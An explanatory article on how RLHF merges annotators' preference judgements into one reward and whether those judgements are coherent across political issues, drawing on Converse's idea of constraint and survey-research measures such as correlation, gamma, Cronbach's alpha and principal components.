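# Coherence of human preference data across issues and whether it can be aggregated

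## How individual ratings become one training target

Preference data are people's recorded judgements of the output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A person, called an annotator, reads two or more answers to the same request and picks the better one, or gives each answer a score. Many annotators work for an hourly rate through online platforms. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements and use them to train models towards the kind of answer people favour.

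Some of the requests concern divisive subjects, such as abortion, taxation or how strict a chatbot should be. Coherence across issues is how well a person's judgement on one such subject predicts their judgement on another. Political scientists have looked for it in opinion surveys for about sixty years. It has received much less attention in preference data, although the usual training method merges everybody's judgements into a single score. If each person's judgements lack this coherence, it may be unclear what that score represents.

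### From a choice to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that has already learned to produce fluent text. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that people are involved at this point because they are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at writing rules for it. Developers therefore ask people to judge specific answers, then fit a function to those judgements.

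In the standard format, each row of the dataset contains a prompt (the user's request or the whole conversation so far), the answer the annotator preferred, and the one they rejected. A row might contain the question of whether a country should admit more refugees, a preferred answer that sets out the arguments on both sides, and a rejected answer in which the model declines to discuss it. When annotators rank several answers, developers often break the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers yields six rows.

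The developer then trains a reward model on these rows. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. No annotator ever states that number. The fitting procedure infers it from the choices, using an assumption about how rewards give rise to choices. The most widely used assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), it sets

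P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences.

The developer computes a penalty for each row, log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))), and adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of the penalties. The penalty is about 0.31 when the preferred answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's and about 1.31 when it is 1 lower, so rows that contradict the current rewards change them more.

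Suppose that 100 annotators compare A and B, and 73 of them choose A. If nothing else constrains the two rewards, the sum is smallest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. The split could arise because all 100 lean towards A but waver, each picking it about 73% of the time, or because 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The rows, and therefore the rewards, are the same in both cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard reading of such data assumes the first case, treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

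This is because the formula contains a prompt, two answers and one reward function, but no term for the person who answered. The total penalty is a plain sum over rows, so a developer could shuffle the annotators' names randomly across the dataset and the fitted reward model would be the same. The shuffle would destroy any connection between one person's judgements on immigration and taxes, but the training never used that connection. The standard form has no parameters for individual annotators, but richer versions do, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Position*, a conference paper on whether annotators' responses reflect real preferences.

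### Training against the reward

The next step uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A second term in the objective penalises the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. A setting called β balances the reward against this penalty, and a larger β gives the reward more weight.

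Under idealised conditions, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × reward). In the example above, A's reward is higher by 1. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 1, the trained model writes A about 73% of the time, which happens to match the split among the annotators. With β at 5, it writes A more than 99% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor when the reward is fitted can grow in this step. Even without any error, the preference of 27 people in 100 can almost disappear from the model's behaviour.

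Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to this scheme, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice before any fitting, which in the example would turn a 73–27 split into a unanimous preference. Each variant still has to settle disagreement, and the basic Bradley–Terry fit is closely related to a classical voting rule.

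### Datasets that record who answered

Many datasets omit annotators' names because training does not need them. Without names, researchers cannot measure how coherent each annotator's judgements are across issues. Suppose 100 annotators each judge one pair of answers about immigration and one pair about taxes. Fifty prefer the restrictive answer on immigration, and fifty prefer the low-tax answer on taxes. If the same fifty people made both choices, one judgement perfectly predicts the other. If only twenty-five people made both, knowing one judgement does not help predict the other. A dataset without names contains the same rows in either case, so no later analysis can recover the overlap.

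*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares public datasets, including HH, a collection of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness. HH holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, an average of almost 1,500 per person, which is far more than in any of the datasets described below. But HH does not separate the comparisons by annotator, so it cannot show whether any one person's judgements were connected.

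A few newer datasets link each judgement to a person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between people around the world and 21 language models, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings of harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues built another, Community Alignment, and calculated how much the typical annotator contributed to it and to PRISM.

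| | PRISM | PluriHarms | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 100 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75, by birth | 1 (United States) | 5 (United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |
| What they judged | Models' answers to prompts of their own | 150 prompts, the same for everyone | Models' answers to set prompts and to prompts of their own |
| Scale | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as 1–100 | 0–100 for harmfulness | Choice of the best of four answers |
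| Judgements per person | Median of 19 sets of answers, in 6 conversations | 150 ratings | Median of 67 choices, in 26 conversations |

PRISM began with a survey about participants' backgrounds, their values and how they wanted a language model to behave. Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on the slider without seeing the numeric score. The best-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's survey answers.

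Letting participants choose their topics makes PRISM realistic, but it also makes their views harder to compare across issues. Someone who asks about abortion may never ask about taxes, and two participants rarely rate the same answer. Ratings also reflect both a person's view of the issue and their view of the writing, so someone may give a clumsy answer a low score even if they agree with it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings and makes scores harder to compare between people. But it also records how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, which a simple choice between them does not.

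In PluriHarms, all 100 participants rated all 150 items, so any two items can be compared across the same people. Li and colleagues fixed the ends of the scale with examples (a question about the weather in Seattle at 0, a request for help with child trafficking at 100) and told participants to place everything else according to their own values. They chose the prompts so that most fell in the disputed middle of the range. They also measured each participant's moral and political outlook, among other traits. However, participants judged requests that a user might send and never saw a model's answer, so PluriHarms is preference data only in a loose sense. Its items also differ mainly in the type and degree of harm, so they are not much like the political issues that opinion surveys cover.

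Community Alignment comes closest to ordinary training data. Annotators chose one of four answers at each turn of a conversation lasting two to four turns. For the first turn, Zhang and colleagues had a model write three of the four answers together and told it to represent diverse values, because answers that models write independently tend to be similar. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset allows some comparison of different people on the same material. However, it doesn't record how strongly annotators preferred the answers they chose.

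Researchers can try to measure coherence across issues with data from these designs if the data include rater identifiers and enough judgements per person, although none of the designs was intended for that purpose.

### Human preferences beside rules and automatic checks

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two newer sources of reward in training alongside RLHF. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer against a known solution, and the result becomes the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric (a list of explicit criteria), have a language model judge the answer against each criterion, and combine the results into a single score. Some developers also train models to follow written principles.

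Anthropic, at least, still uses human preference data alongside these methods. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the later stages of training aimed at behaviour in line with a published constitution, which describes the values the model should have. The company also engages crowd workers to help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus, and adds that user feedback, for instance through the thumbs buttons in the product, may also enter training.

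The summary does not separate preferences that people expressed from those that other models generated, so it is unknown how much human judgement shaped the finished system. Other companies may work differently. Ghafouri and colleagues say more broadly that preference-based training remains central to safety, personalisation and evaluation, though they allow that its importance may decline. Their view seems plausible particularly for contested subjects such as euthanasia, where a program cannot check an answer as it can check a proof, because there is no known solution.

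Human preferences can also re-enter training indirectly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes research systems that turn people's preferences into scoring rubrics, though this isn't evidence of what leading companies do. Halpern and colleagues argue that a constitution moves the aggregation problem to the choice of principles, because someone has to combine people's views about which ones to include.

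On immigration, an annotator might prefer the answer that stresses limits on arrivals. On euthanasia, she might prefer the one that stresses a patient's right to decide, and on taxes, the one that defends higher rates to pay for public services. Her three choices become three rows in the dataset, and training adds their penalties to those from everyone else's rows.

A rater's judgements are stable if she would make the same choices again next month. They are coherent across issues if her choice on immigration helps to predict her choice on taxes. She could easily make the same choices for years without any of them helping to predict the others. Whether her judgements can be combined with those of people who chose differently depends on the rule for combining them as well as on her. It is still unsettled whether anything connects her choices, and whether a single score built partly from them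 needs such a connection to be justified.

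## What coherence across issues means

The standard definition comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, an essay on American voters by the political scientist Philip Converse (1964). He called a set of ideas and attitudes a belief system if there was "constraint" among them, and he gave constraint two meanings.

In the static sense, constraint is the degree to which we can predict a person's other attitudes from one we already know. Converse's example was someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American state pension. That person is probably a conservative, and probably also opposes nationalising industries and a steeply progressive income tax. In the dynamic sense, constraint is the probability that a person who changed her mind on one subject would feel a need to change it on another.

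Coherence across issues is constraint in the static sense. Dynamic constraint is a stronger condition, under which an annotator who was persuaded to change her view on immigration would feel obliged to reconsider her view on taxes too. Surveys and preference datasets record people's answers, but they rarely record people as they change their minds.

### Why some views go together

Converse traced constraint to logic, psychology and social life, and he thought that logic mattered least and social life most.

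Converse's example of a logical constraint was the government budget. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less revenue and improve its balance. Yet American adults who favoured more welfare services also tended to be keener on cutting taxes. A contradiction only affects someone's views if they consider the conflicting ideas together. Converse cited an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the steps of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students without telling them that the steps were related. When the students answered again a week later, their answers contradicted each other less. If answering related questions is enough to make people more consistent, annotators who judge many answers on related subjects may become more coherent as they work.

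Psychological constraint usually comes from some broad value or picture of the world. A belief in the survival of the fittest, for example, can connect a person's views on welfare, business and charity. These connections feel logical to that person, but other people connect the same ideas differently. The Shakers, an American religious sect that held property in common, dressed plainly and withdrew from the wider world, much as the Amish do. But unlike the Amish, who shun much new technology, the Shakers prized labour-saving inventions and built an early version of the washing machine.

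Social constraint arises in two ways. First, a person's place in society can give her an interest in several policies at once, whether or not she sees any link between them. Second, a few people work out a wide-ranging set of views and pass it on as a package. Most people who adopt the package learn which views go together, but far fewer learn why. Converse guessed that a large majority of Americans had absorbed the idea that Communists were atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. (Neither estimate was a survey result.) Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, add that people seek out others who already share their views, which reinforces the packages.

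The views that go together can change over time. When Converse wrote, the American campaign against alcohol seemed to fit naturally with the small-town Republican right. About eighty years earlier, it had important supporters on the urban left, who argued for it equally well. A correlation between two views in a population is therefore poor evidence that either one supports the other.

### Other kinds of consistency

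Imagine 1,000 people who each got their view on immigration from one coin toss in childhood and their view on taxes from another, and have kept both views since. They give the same answer when anyone repeats a question (stability) or rewords it (framing consistency). Those who prefer a strict answer on immigration to a balanced one, and the balanced one to a permissive one, also prefer the strict answer to the permissive one (transitivity). Those who want fewer refugees also want fewer work visas (consistency within one topic), and none of them holds contradictory beliefs (logical consistency). But their views on immigration don't help predict their views on taxes, so their coherence across issues is zero.

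Each kind of consistency can also fail while others hold. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator in PluriHarms who scored one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness, and another request with much the same meaning at 0. The annotator might well give the same two scores a month later, which would make their answers stable over time but inconsistent across framings. Another person might give the same answer under every wording today but change their mind by next month.

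Transitivity concerns three or more options on a single question. A person can rank three answers on immigration without contradiction today and in a different order tomorrow. She can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A among three answers of similar quality, and still take the conservative side on every issue when the options differ sharply.

Consistency within one topic is easy to mistake for coherence across issues, because both involve comparing a person's answers to different questions. Ma and Powell asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of subjects. They reported correlations between the answers, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Agreement that the government should prioritise climate change had a correlation of 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society. Climate change and guns seem to have little in common,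 so this is coherence across issues. They also found that statements with similar wording tended to have stronger associations, but the tendency was modest (a correlation of 0.33). A researcher who compares only questions about immigration may therefore learn little about whether views on immigration are correlated with views on other subjects.

People can even be coherent across issues because they hold the same contradictory preferences. If exactly the same people wanted higher spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, each preference would predict the other two perfectly, although no government could deliver all three.

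Inter-annotator agreement compares different people's judgements of the same item. Suppose a population splits into two equal camps that take opposite sides on every issue. Coherence across issues is then perfect, but two people picked at random agree only about half the time. If everybody takes the same side, agreement is complete, but nobody can measure coherence because there are no differences to predict. Annotators may also disagree because they understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each could apply their own reading consistently, so repeating the questions would not expose the misunderstanding.

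Stability is more closely tied to coherence than the others are. Converse pointed out that instability in an answer limits how well anything else can predict it. If a person's answers on taxes change at random from month to month, even a stable view on immigration will predict them poorly. But unstable answers can still be coherent when the changes are not random. Someone who adopts the whole programme of whichever party she heard last would be unstable over a year but coherent on any given day.

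### Answers without a settled opinion

These examples assume that people have views to report, but Converse concluded that many do not. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. The 1956 answers also predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1956 answers should have been less accurate predictors.

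Converse proposed that on some issues one part of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else answers as if by tossing a coin. Researchers now call these random answers non-attitudes. People with no opinion answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse tested the idea on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. If he was right, everyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 had answered at random, so their 1958 answers should not have correlated with their 1960 answers. The correlation was 0.004. Those who had not switched should have been a mixture of people with opinions and people whose random answers happened to match. For them the model implied a correlation of 0.47, and Converse found 0.49.

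The fit is impressive, but Converse picked this question because he thought it was the most likely to fit, and his other questions fit less well. He also noticed that people who care about an issue but feel exactly torn would produce the same random pattern. He thought this explanation was absurd for the question about private business, because everyone without a fixed opinion would have to be torn exactly fifty-fifty, with nobody leaning 60% or 70% one way. He accepted that he could not rule out a spread of such leanings for the other questions.

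In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) assume that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and no ready-made opinion as specific as the typical survey question. In their account, people answer from whichever ideas come to mind first when they are asked.

As a simplified example, suppose a woman has ten considerations about refugees, seven in favour of admitting more and three against, and she answers from whichever one comes to mind. She will favour admission 70% of the time and give the same answer on two occasions 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Suppose also that her considerations about taxes lean left by seven to three, and that everyone else leans seven to three in the same direction on both issues. People's leanings then line up perfectly across the two issues, but a person's answers on refugees and taxes point the same way only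 58% of the time, barely better than a guess. On this account, weak coherence between single answers can hide a strong connection between leanings, which should become visible when researchers average many answers on each issue.

The evidence for the model is mixed. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) found that changing how a question framed an issue altered the pattern of support in two of the four areas tested. It found only modest support for the idea that including such frames makes answers more stable. Zaller later acknowledged that his model had overlooked some less conventional attitudes, which political leaders find harder to shape.

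Psychologists reached a related view through experiments on choice. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. In the best-known experiments, people choose option A over option B, but give B a higher number when asked to rate each one. If they were reporting a preference they already had, the method of asking shouldn't matter. The shifts are systematic rather than random because a constructed preference responds to something in the question.

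Such preferences can look coherent for a short time. Simon and colleagues (2008) reported that people's preferences shifted to support a decision they were making, then returned to their earlier state within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An annotator might likewise judge several answers by a concern the first one raised, then judge by a different concern in the next session.

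The accounts lead to different expectations about what researchers should find:

| | Same question a month later | Same question in new words | Question on another issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Same answer only by chance | Same answer only by chance | No connection |
| Constructed preference | Similar answer if the setting is similar | Answer shifts in a consistent direction | Connection if both questions raise the same concern |
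| Sampled considerations | Same answer more often when the considerations are one-sided | Answer shifts if the words bring other considerations to mind | Weak connection between single answers, possibly a stronger one between averages |
| Settled opinion | Same answer | Same answer | Connection or none, depending on the person's views |

The rows can be hard to tell apart in practice, because unstable scores can be labelled differently depending on the content being scored. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. They count this as a non-attitude because a greeting offers so little to have a preference about. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a constructed preference, since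 the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

If non-attitudes are common, low coherence between two issues in a whole population may only mean that few people have opinions on both. When Converse looked only at people who seemed to have real opinions on both, the connections were much stronger, and closer to those he found among candidates for Congress. *Issue Voting, Cognitive Processes, and Rational Choice* (Rapoport, 1978) reported a similar result from a survey that questioned people twice, two weeks apart. Attitudes that stayed the same were much more closely connected to people's values and beliefs than attitudes that changed.

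### Populations and people

Even when everyone has a settled opinion, a correlation between two views describes the group, not how each person connects them. Suppose that half of 100 people want less immigration and lower taxes, and the other half want more immigration and higher taxes. The correlation between the two views is 1. If five people from each half are replaced by ten who want less immigration and higher taxes, because they believe that generous public services depend on limiting immigration, the correlation falls to about 0.82. Those ten people account for the entire fall, although each of them has a reason that connects the two views and the other 90 may have none. With 25 people in each of the four possible combinations, the correlation would be zero even if all 100 could explain how their views fit together.

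Converse conceded that correlations across a population cannot show how any individual's beliefs fit together, and he considered the objection that less informed people might have belief systems that were well organised but idiosyncratic. He replied that idiosyncratic systems should at least be stable, and the repeated interviews showed that most answers were not. This is a good reply to the claim that most of the public had hidden systems of this kind, but it does not apply to the minority whose answers stayed the same. It is also weaker if some of the instability came from people who were torn, since they may have had plenty of reasons on each side.

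Rapoport argued that researchers should study individuals directly. He proposed asking people how much they care about values such as freedom and equality, and which policies they think would help or harm those values, then checking whether their attitudes to the policies follow from their answers. In his example, many people might judge whether a Communist should hold public office by the effect on national security, and judge publicly funded medicine by its effect on equality. Their attitudes on the two issues could correlate across the population, but neither would depend on the other. On this view, a person's attitudes on two issues can depend on each other only if the person judges both by the same value.

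Whether a combination of views is unusual also depends on where the person lives. *SimPol* (Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used a 2016 survey to compare political beliefs in 23 European countries. How people placed themselves on the left-right scale was a fairly consistent guide to their other beliefs in Western Europe, but much less so in Eastern Europe. Someone who moved from Britain to Russia without changing any opinions could go from predictable to unpredictable.

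In the United States, researchers have mostly looked for coherence along the line from liberal to conservative. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026), in *A political spectrograph*, argue that people who depart from that line may still have another kind of ideology. They also argue that much of the public learns the liberal–conservative scale like a foreign language, to communicate their politics, but does not use it to form opinions. Their survey of 508 Americans supports the claim about communication, since people largely agreed on where political statements belonged on the scale. It is weaker evidence that other principles underlie people's opinions, and the researchers leave that question open.

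### Prediction and reasons

A nurse might oppose both abortion and the death penalty because she thinks deliberate killing is always wrong. In the United States, opposition to abortion is more common among conservatives, and opposition to the death penalty is more common among liberals. Someone who knows only this pattern and her view on abortion will probably guess wrong about her view on the death penalty, so she lowers the coherence of the population. But her principle is enough to predict both views, and probably her view on euthanasia too. If she came to accept deliberate killing in some circumstances, she would have to reconsider all three. Her views therefore have constraint in Converse's dynamic sense, even though she is an exception to the population correlation.

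A party loyalist shows the opposite pattern. His answers match his party's programme so closely that any one of them predicts the rest, but he could not explain why the party's policy on abortion belongs with its policy on trade. If the party reversed its position on trade, he would follow without changing his view on abortion. Trusting a party can be a reason to accept its positions, just as trusting a doctor can be a reason to accept a diagnosis, but it does not directly connect trade with abortion.

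A party supporter's coherence also depends on having heard the party's position. Converse described a man who called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working men like him. Asked about electric power and housing, the man felt strongly that the government should leave them to private business. Converse thought he would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists believed. That information would have made his answers more coherent without improving his understanding of the issue.

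An economist who judges every issue on its facts is harder to classify. She supports a carbon tax, opposes rent control and wants stricter gun laws. Knowing one of these conclusions doesn't help predict the next, so her coherence across issues is low. This seems to describe her conclusions fairly without criticizing her. However, she can't decide from facts about rents alone whether cheaper housing matters more than a landlord's income, so she must also be applying some standard. If she always asks what a policy does for the poorest people, her judgements share a reason even though her conclusions follow no pattern. Rapoport's questions about values might reveal this shared reason, but correlating her answers with other people's would not.

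Coherence can therefore mean two things. Statistical coherence is how much knowing a person's judgement on one issue helps us predict their judgement on another, within a particular population. Coherence of reasons is how far a person's judgements rest on considerations that she applies across issues, so that giving up one consideration would mean revising several judgements. The loyalist's judgements have high statistical coherence but little coherence of reasons. The nurse's judgements have strong coherence of reasons, but they reduce statistical coherence in the population.

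Choices and scores alone can provide evidence of statistical coherence if the data identify who gave them. But they don't show whether a person is following a principle or a party when both lead to the same answers. To find out, a researcher would have to ask for the person's reasons or find an issue on which the party has just changed its position.

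## How coherence across issues is measured

Researchers usually start from a table with one row for each person and one column for each issue. Each cell holds a number for the person's position, such as 1 for wanting fewer refugees and 0 for wanting more. Measures of statistical coherence summarise how well the columns predict one another. Different measures summarise different features of the table, so the same population can look coherent on one measure and incoherent on another.

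### Correlations between pairs of issues

The most common starting point is the Pearson correlation between two columns, x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The numerator is positive when people who are above average on one issue tend to be above average on the other. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. The square of r is the share of the variance in one column explained by a straight-line prediction from the other, so a correlation of 0.2 explains 4%. If both issues are yes-or-no questions that split the public evenly, a correlation of 0.2 lets us correctly guess a person's side on one from their side on the other 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

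Converse used a different coefficient, now usually called gamma, which the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal had proposed. It considers every pair of people who differ on both issues. A pair is concordant if the person who is more conservative on one issue is also more conservative on the other, and discordant if not. Then

gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

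Suppose 50 people want less immigration and lower taxes, 30 want more immigration and lower taxes, 20 want more immigration and higher taxes, and nobody wants less immigration and higher taxes. There are 50 × 20 = 1,000 concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so gamma is 1, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.5. Gamma is 1 because everyone who wants less immigration also wants lower taxes, and it leaves out the other 3,950 pairs, in which the two people agree on at least one issue. On yes-or-no questions gamma is never closer to zero than the Pearson correlation, so comparing Converse's figures directly with modern correlations is misleading.

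For more than two issues, a researcher can average the correlations over all the pairs, of which ten issues have 45. The average only makes sense if high numbers mean the same political direction on every issue, since otherwise positive and negative correlations cancel. Converse avoided this problem by ignoring the sign of each coefficient. However, chance correlations then don't cancel either. With 100 people and no real connection between any of the issues, the average size of a correlation would still be about 0.08.

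The average also depends on which issues the researcher chose. In *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020) treat two topics as overlapping when some of the same arguments apply to both, as with the rights of transgender people and of same-sex couples. A questionnaire with several such pairs will probably produce a higher average than one with ten topics that don't overlap, even if the same people answer both. But in American election surveys, Baumann and colleagues also found pairs of topics on which opinions lined up more than the similarity of the topics could easily explain.

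### Alpha and the first component

Cronbach's alpha comes from psychological testing, where it estimates how reliable a total score is. In this case the total would be a liberal–conservative score that adds up a person's positions on all the issues. *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the standardised version, for k issues with an average correlation of r̄:

alpha = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

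With ten issues and an average correlation of 0.2 between them, alpha is 2 / 2.8, or 0.71. Researchers generally take values above 0.70 to indicate good reliability, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the PROMIS® Depression Item Bank*, a study of a depression questionnaire. A researcher could therefore report that people's views on the ten issues form a reliable ideological scale.

Another researcher might run a principal component analysis on the same table. This method scales every column to a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The variance of that sum is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and dividing it by the number of issues gives the first component's share of the total variance. If there are 10 issues and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the first eigenvalue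 is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the share is 28%. The second researcher could report that 72% of the variation in people's views is unrelated to the main ideological dimension.

Both reports would be accurate. Alpha describes the total score, in which a person's quirks on individual issues partly cancel out, while the first component's share describes the individual answers, which keep those quirks. With 100 issues instead of ten, and the same correlation of 0.2 between every pair, alpha rises to 0.96 while the first component's share falls to 21%. Someone's view on one issue would still predict their view on another just as poorly.

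The 28% also needs a baseline. If ten issues were completely unrelated, the first component would still account for 10% of the variance, and in a sample of 100 people chance alone would raise this to around 15%. Even when a questionnaire covers a single subject, the figure isn't always much higher than 28%. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014), a study of group discussions, used ten items about women in the workforce. Alpha was 0.76, but the first factor (which is similar to the first component) accounted for only 32% of the variance.

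*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* warns that alpha cannot show that a scale measures only one dimension. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, repeats Cortina's calculation for a scale that measures three unrelated things, where items that measure the same thing correlate at 0.30. Alpha rises from 0.28 with six items to 0.64 with eighteen, although the scale still measures three unrelated things.

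The first component's share of the variance also fails to show whether the issues form one group or several. Suppose five of the ten issues are economic and five are moral, with every correlation 0.45 within each group and zero between the groups. The average correlation is still 0.2, alpha is still 0.71, and the first component still has 28% of the variance. But the second component also has 28%, compared with 8% when all ten issues are equally correlated. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people judge AI answers on political subjects, reported that its second component captured almost as much variation as the first. If it had reported only the first, which roughly follows the liberal–conservative line, readers could easily have assumed that there was a single ideology.

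### Belief networks

A belief network gives more detail than a single number. Each belief is a node, and an edge connects two beliefs that are statistically dependent. The edge's weight shows how strong the connection is and whether it is positive or negative. Researchers can look for clusters of beliefs, or add up the absolute values of the weights at each node to find the most strongly connected beliefs.

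The picture depends heavily on how the researcher draws the edges. Burattini Freire and colleagues used three methods on their European survey. Kendall correlation is the closest to gamma, since it also compares concordant and discordant pairs. Partial correlation keeps only the association that remains after accounting for the other beliefs. With one other belief z, the formula is

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

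If views on immigration and taxes have a correlation of 0.25, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with party loyalty, their partial correlation controlling for party loyalty is zero. The network would connect both views to party loyalty but not to each other. The third method searches for the network that allows the shortest combined description of the network and the data. Burattini Freire and colleagues preferred it because it produced sparser networks without discarding too many weak edges.

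Partial correlations are useful for identifying which beliefs are directly connected, but they can hide a shared ideology. When ten issues all have correlations of 0.2 with each other, each partial correlation is only about 0.08, because controlling for the other eight issues removes most of what any two share. A method that drops weak edges might therefore show ten unconnected nodes for a population whose alpha is 0.71.

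A belief network, like a correlation, describes a population rather than any one person's mind. To study how polarisation develops, Burattini Freire and colleagues simulated 2,000 identical people and gave each the belief network of their whole country. This assumption was convenient for the simulation, but the survey did not show that any individual has that network.

### Predicting a hidden answer

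Converse's definition suggests a more direct test: hide a person's answer on one issue and try to predict it from their other answers. The researcher fits a statistical model to one set of people and tests it on another set, so that the model can't succeed by memorising. The usual score for numerical answers is

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average answer for every person. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline should be guessing the majority's answer. If 80% of people support a policy, a model that is right 80% of the time may have learned nothing about how their views on different issues are related.

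This test separates the two populations that looked the same earlier. The figures below assume a large sample and a straight-line prediction.

| | All ten issues equally connected | Two unrelated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standardised alpha | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share on first component | 28% | 28% |
| Share on second component | 8% | 28% |
| One answer predicted from the other nine | 14% of variance | 34% of variance |
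| One answer predicted only from the five issues in the other group | 11% of variance | 0% |

When issues form two separate groups, a person's view on income tax is fairly predictable from their views on the minimum wage and public spending, but not from their views on abortion and euthanasia. A researcher who hides one of five economic answers and predicts it using the other four will report higher coherence than one who hides all five, who will find no coherence between the groups. The second test is usually more informative about coherence across issues, since the first may mostly measure consistency within a broad topic.

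Prediction can also reveal patterns that correlations miss. Suppose people divide evenly among the four combinations of liberal and conservative views on immigration and taxes, and want stricter gun laws exactly when those two views are both liberal or both conservative. No two issues are correlated, yet a person's answers on any two determine the third. This example is contrived, but *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues, 2024) shows that populations with the same connections between pairs of issues can differ in how views align across three or more issues.

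Their measure sets one issue aside and sorts people into groups that gave identical answers on all the others. It calculates how similar this grouping is to the division of opinion on the issue set aside, for example by how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about their answer. It then repeats this for every issue and averages the results:

A = (1/k) × Σ S(Tᵢ, Cᵢ)

Tᵢ is the division of people on issue i, Cᵢ is their grouping based on the remaining issues, and S measures the similarity between the two. The drawback is that the number of possible groups grows very quickly as issues are added. Nine yes-or-no issues allow 512 combinations, so in a survey of a few hundred people many groups would contain only one person, and each such group would trivially predict its member's remaining answer. Iannucci and colleagues therefore compare the score with the alignment expected by chance.

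Being able to predict a person's view on one issue from their view on another doesn't show that they would revise one after changing the other. Coppock and Green (2022) tested this in survey experiments on members of the public and political elites. Even among people whose attitudes were connected in the static sense, that one attitude predicted another, changing one did not necessarily change related ones.

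### Random error and attenuation

All these measures generally come out lower when people's answers contain random error. Classical test theory treats each observed answer as a true position plus an error. The reliability of an answer is the share of its variance that comes from true positions. If the errors on two issues are unrelated, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

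Measurement error makes the correlation between answers on two issues look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation. If both sets of answers have a reliability of 0.5, error doubles the variance of each set but leaves their covariance unchanged, so a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.2. To correct for this, a researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

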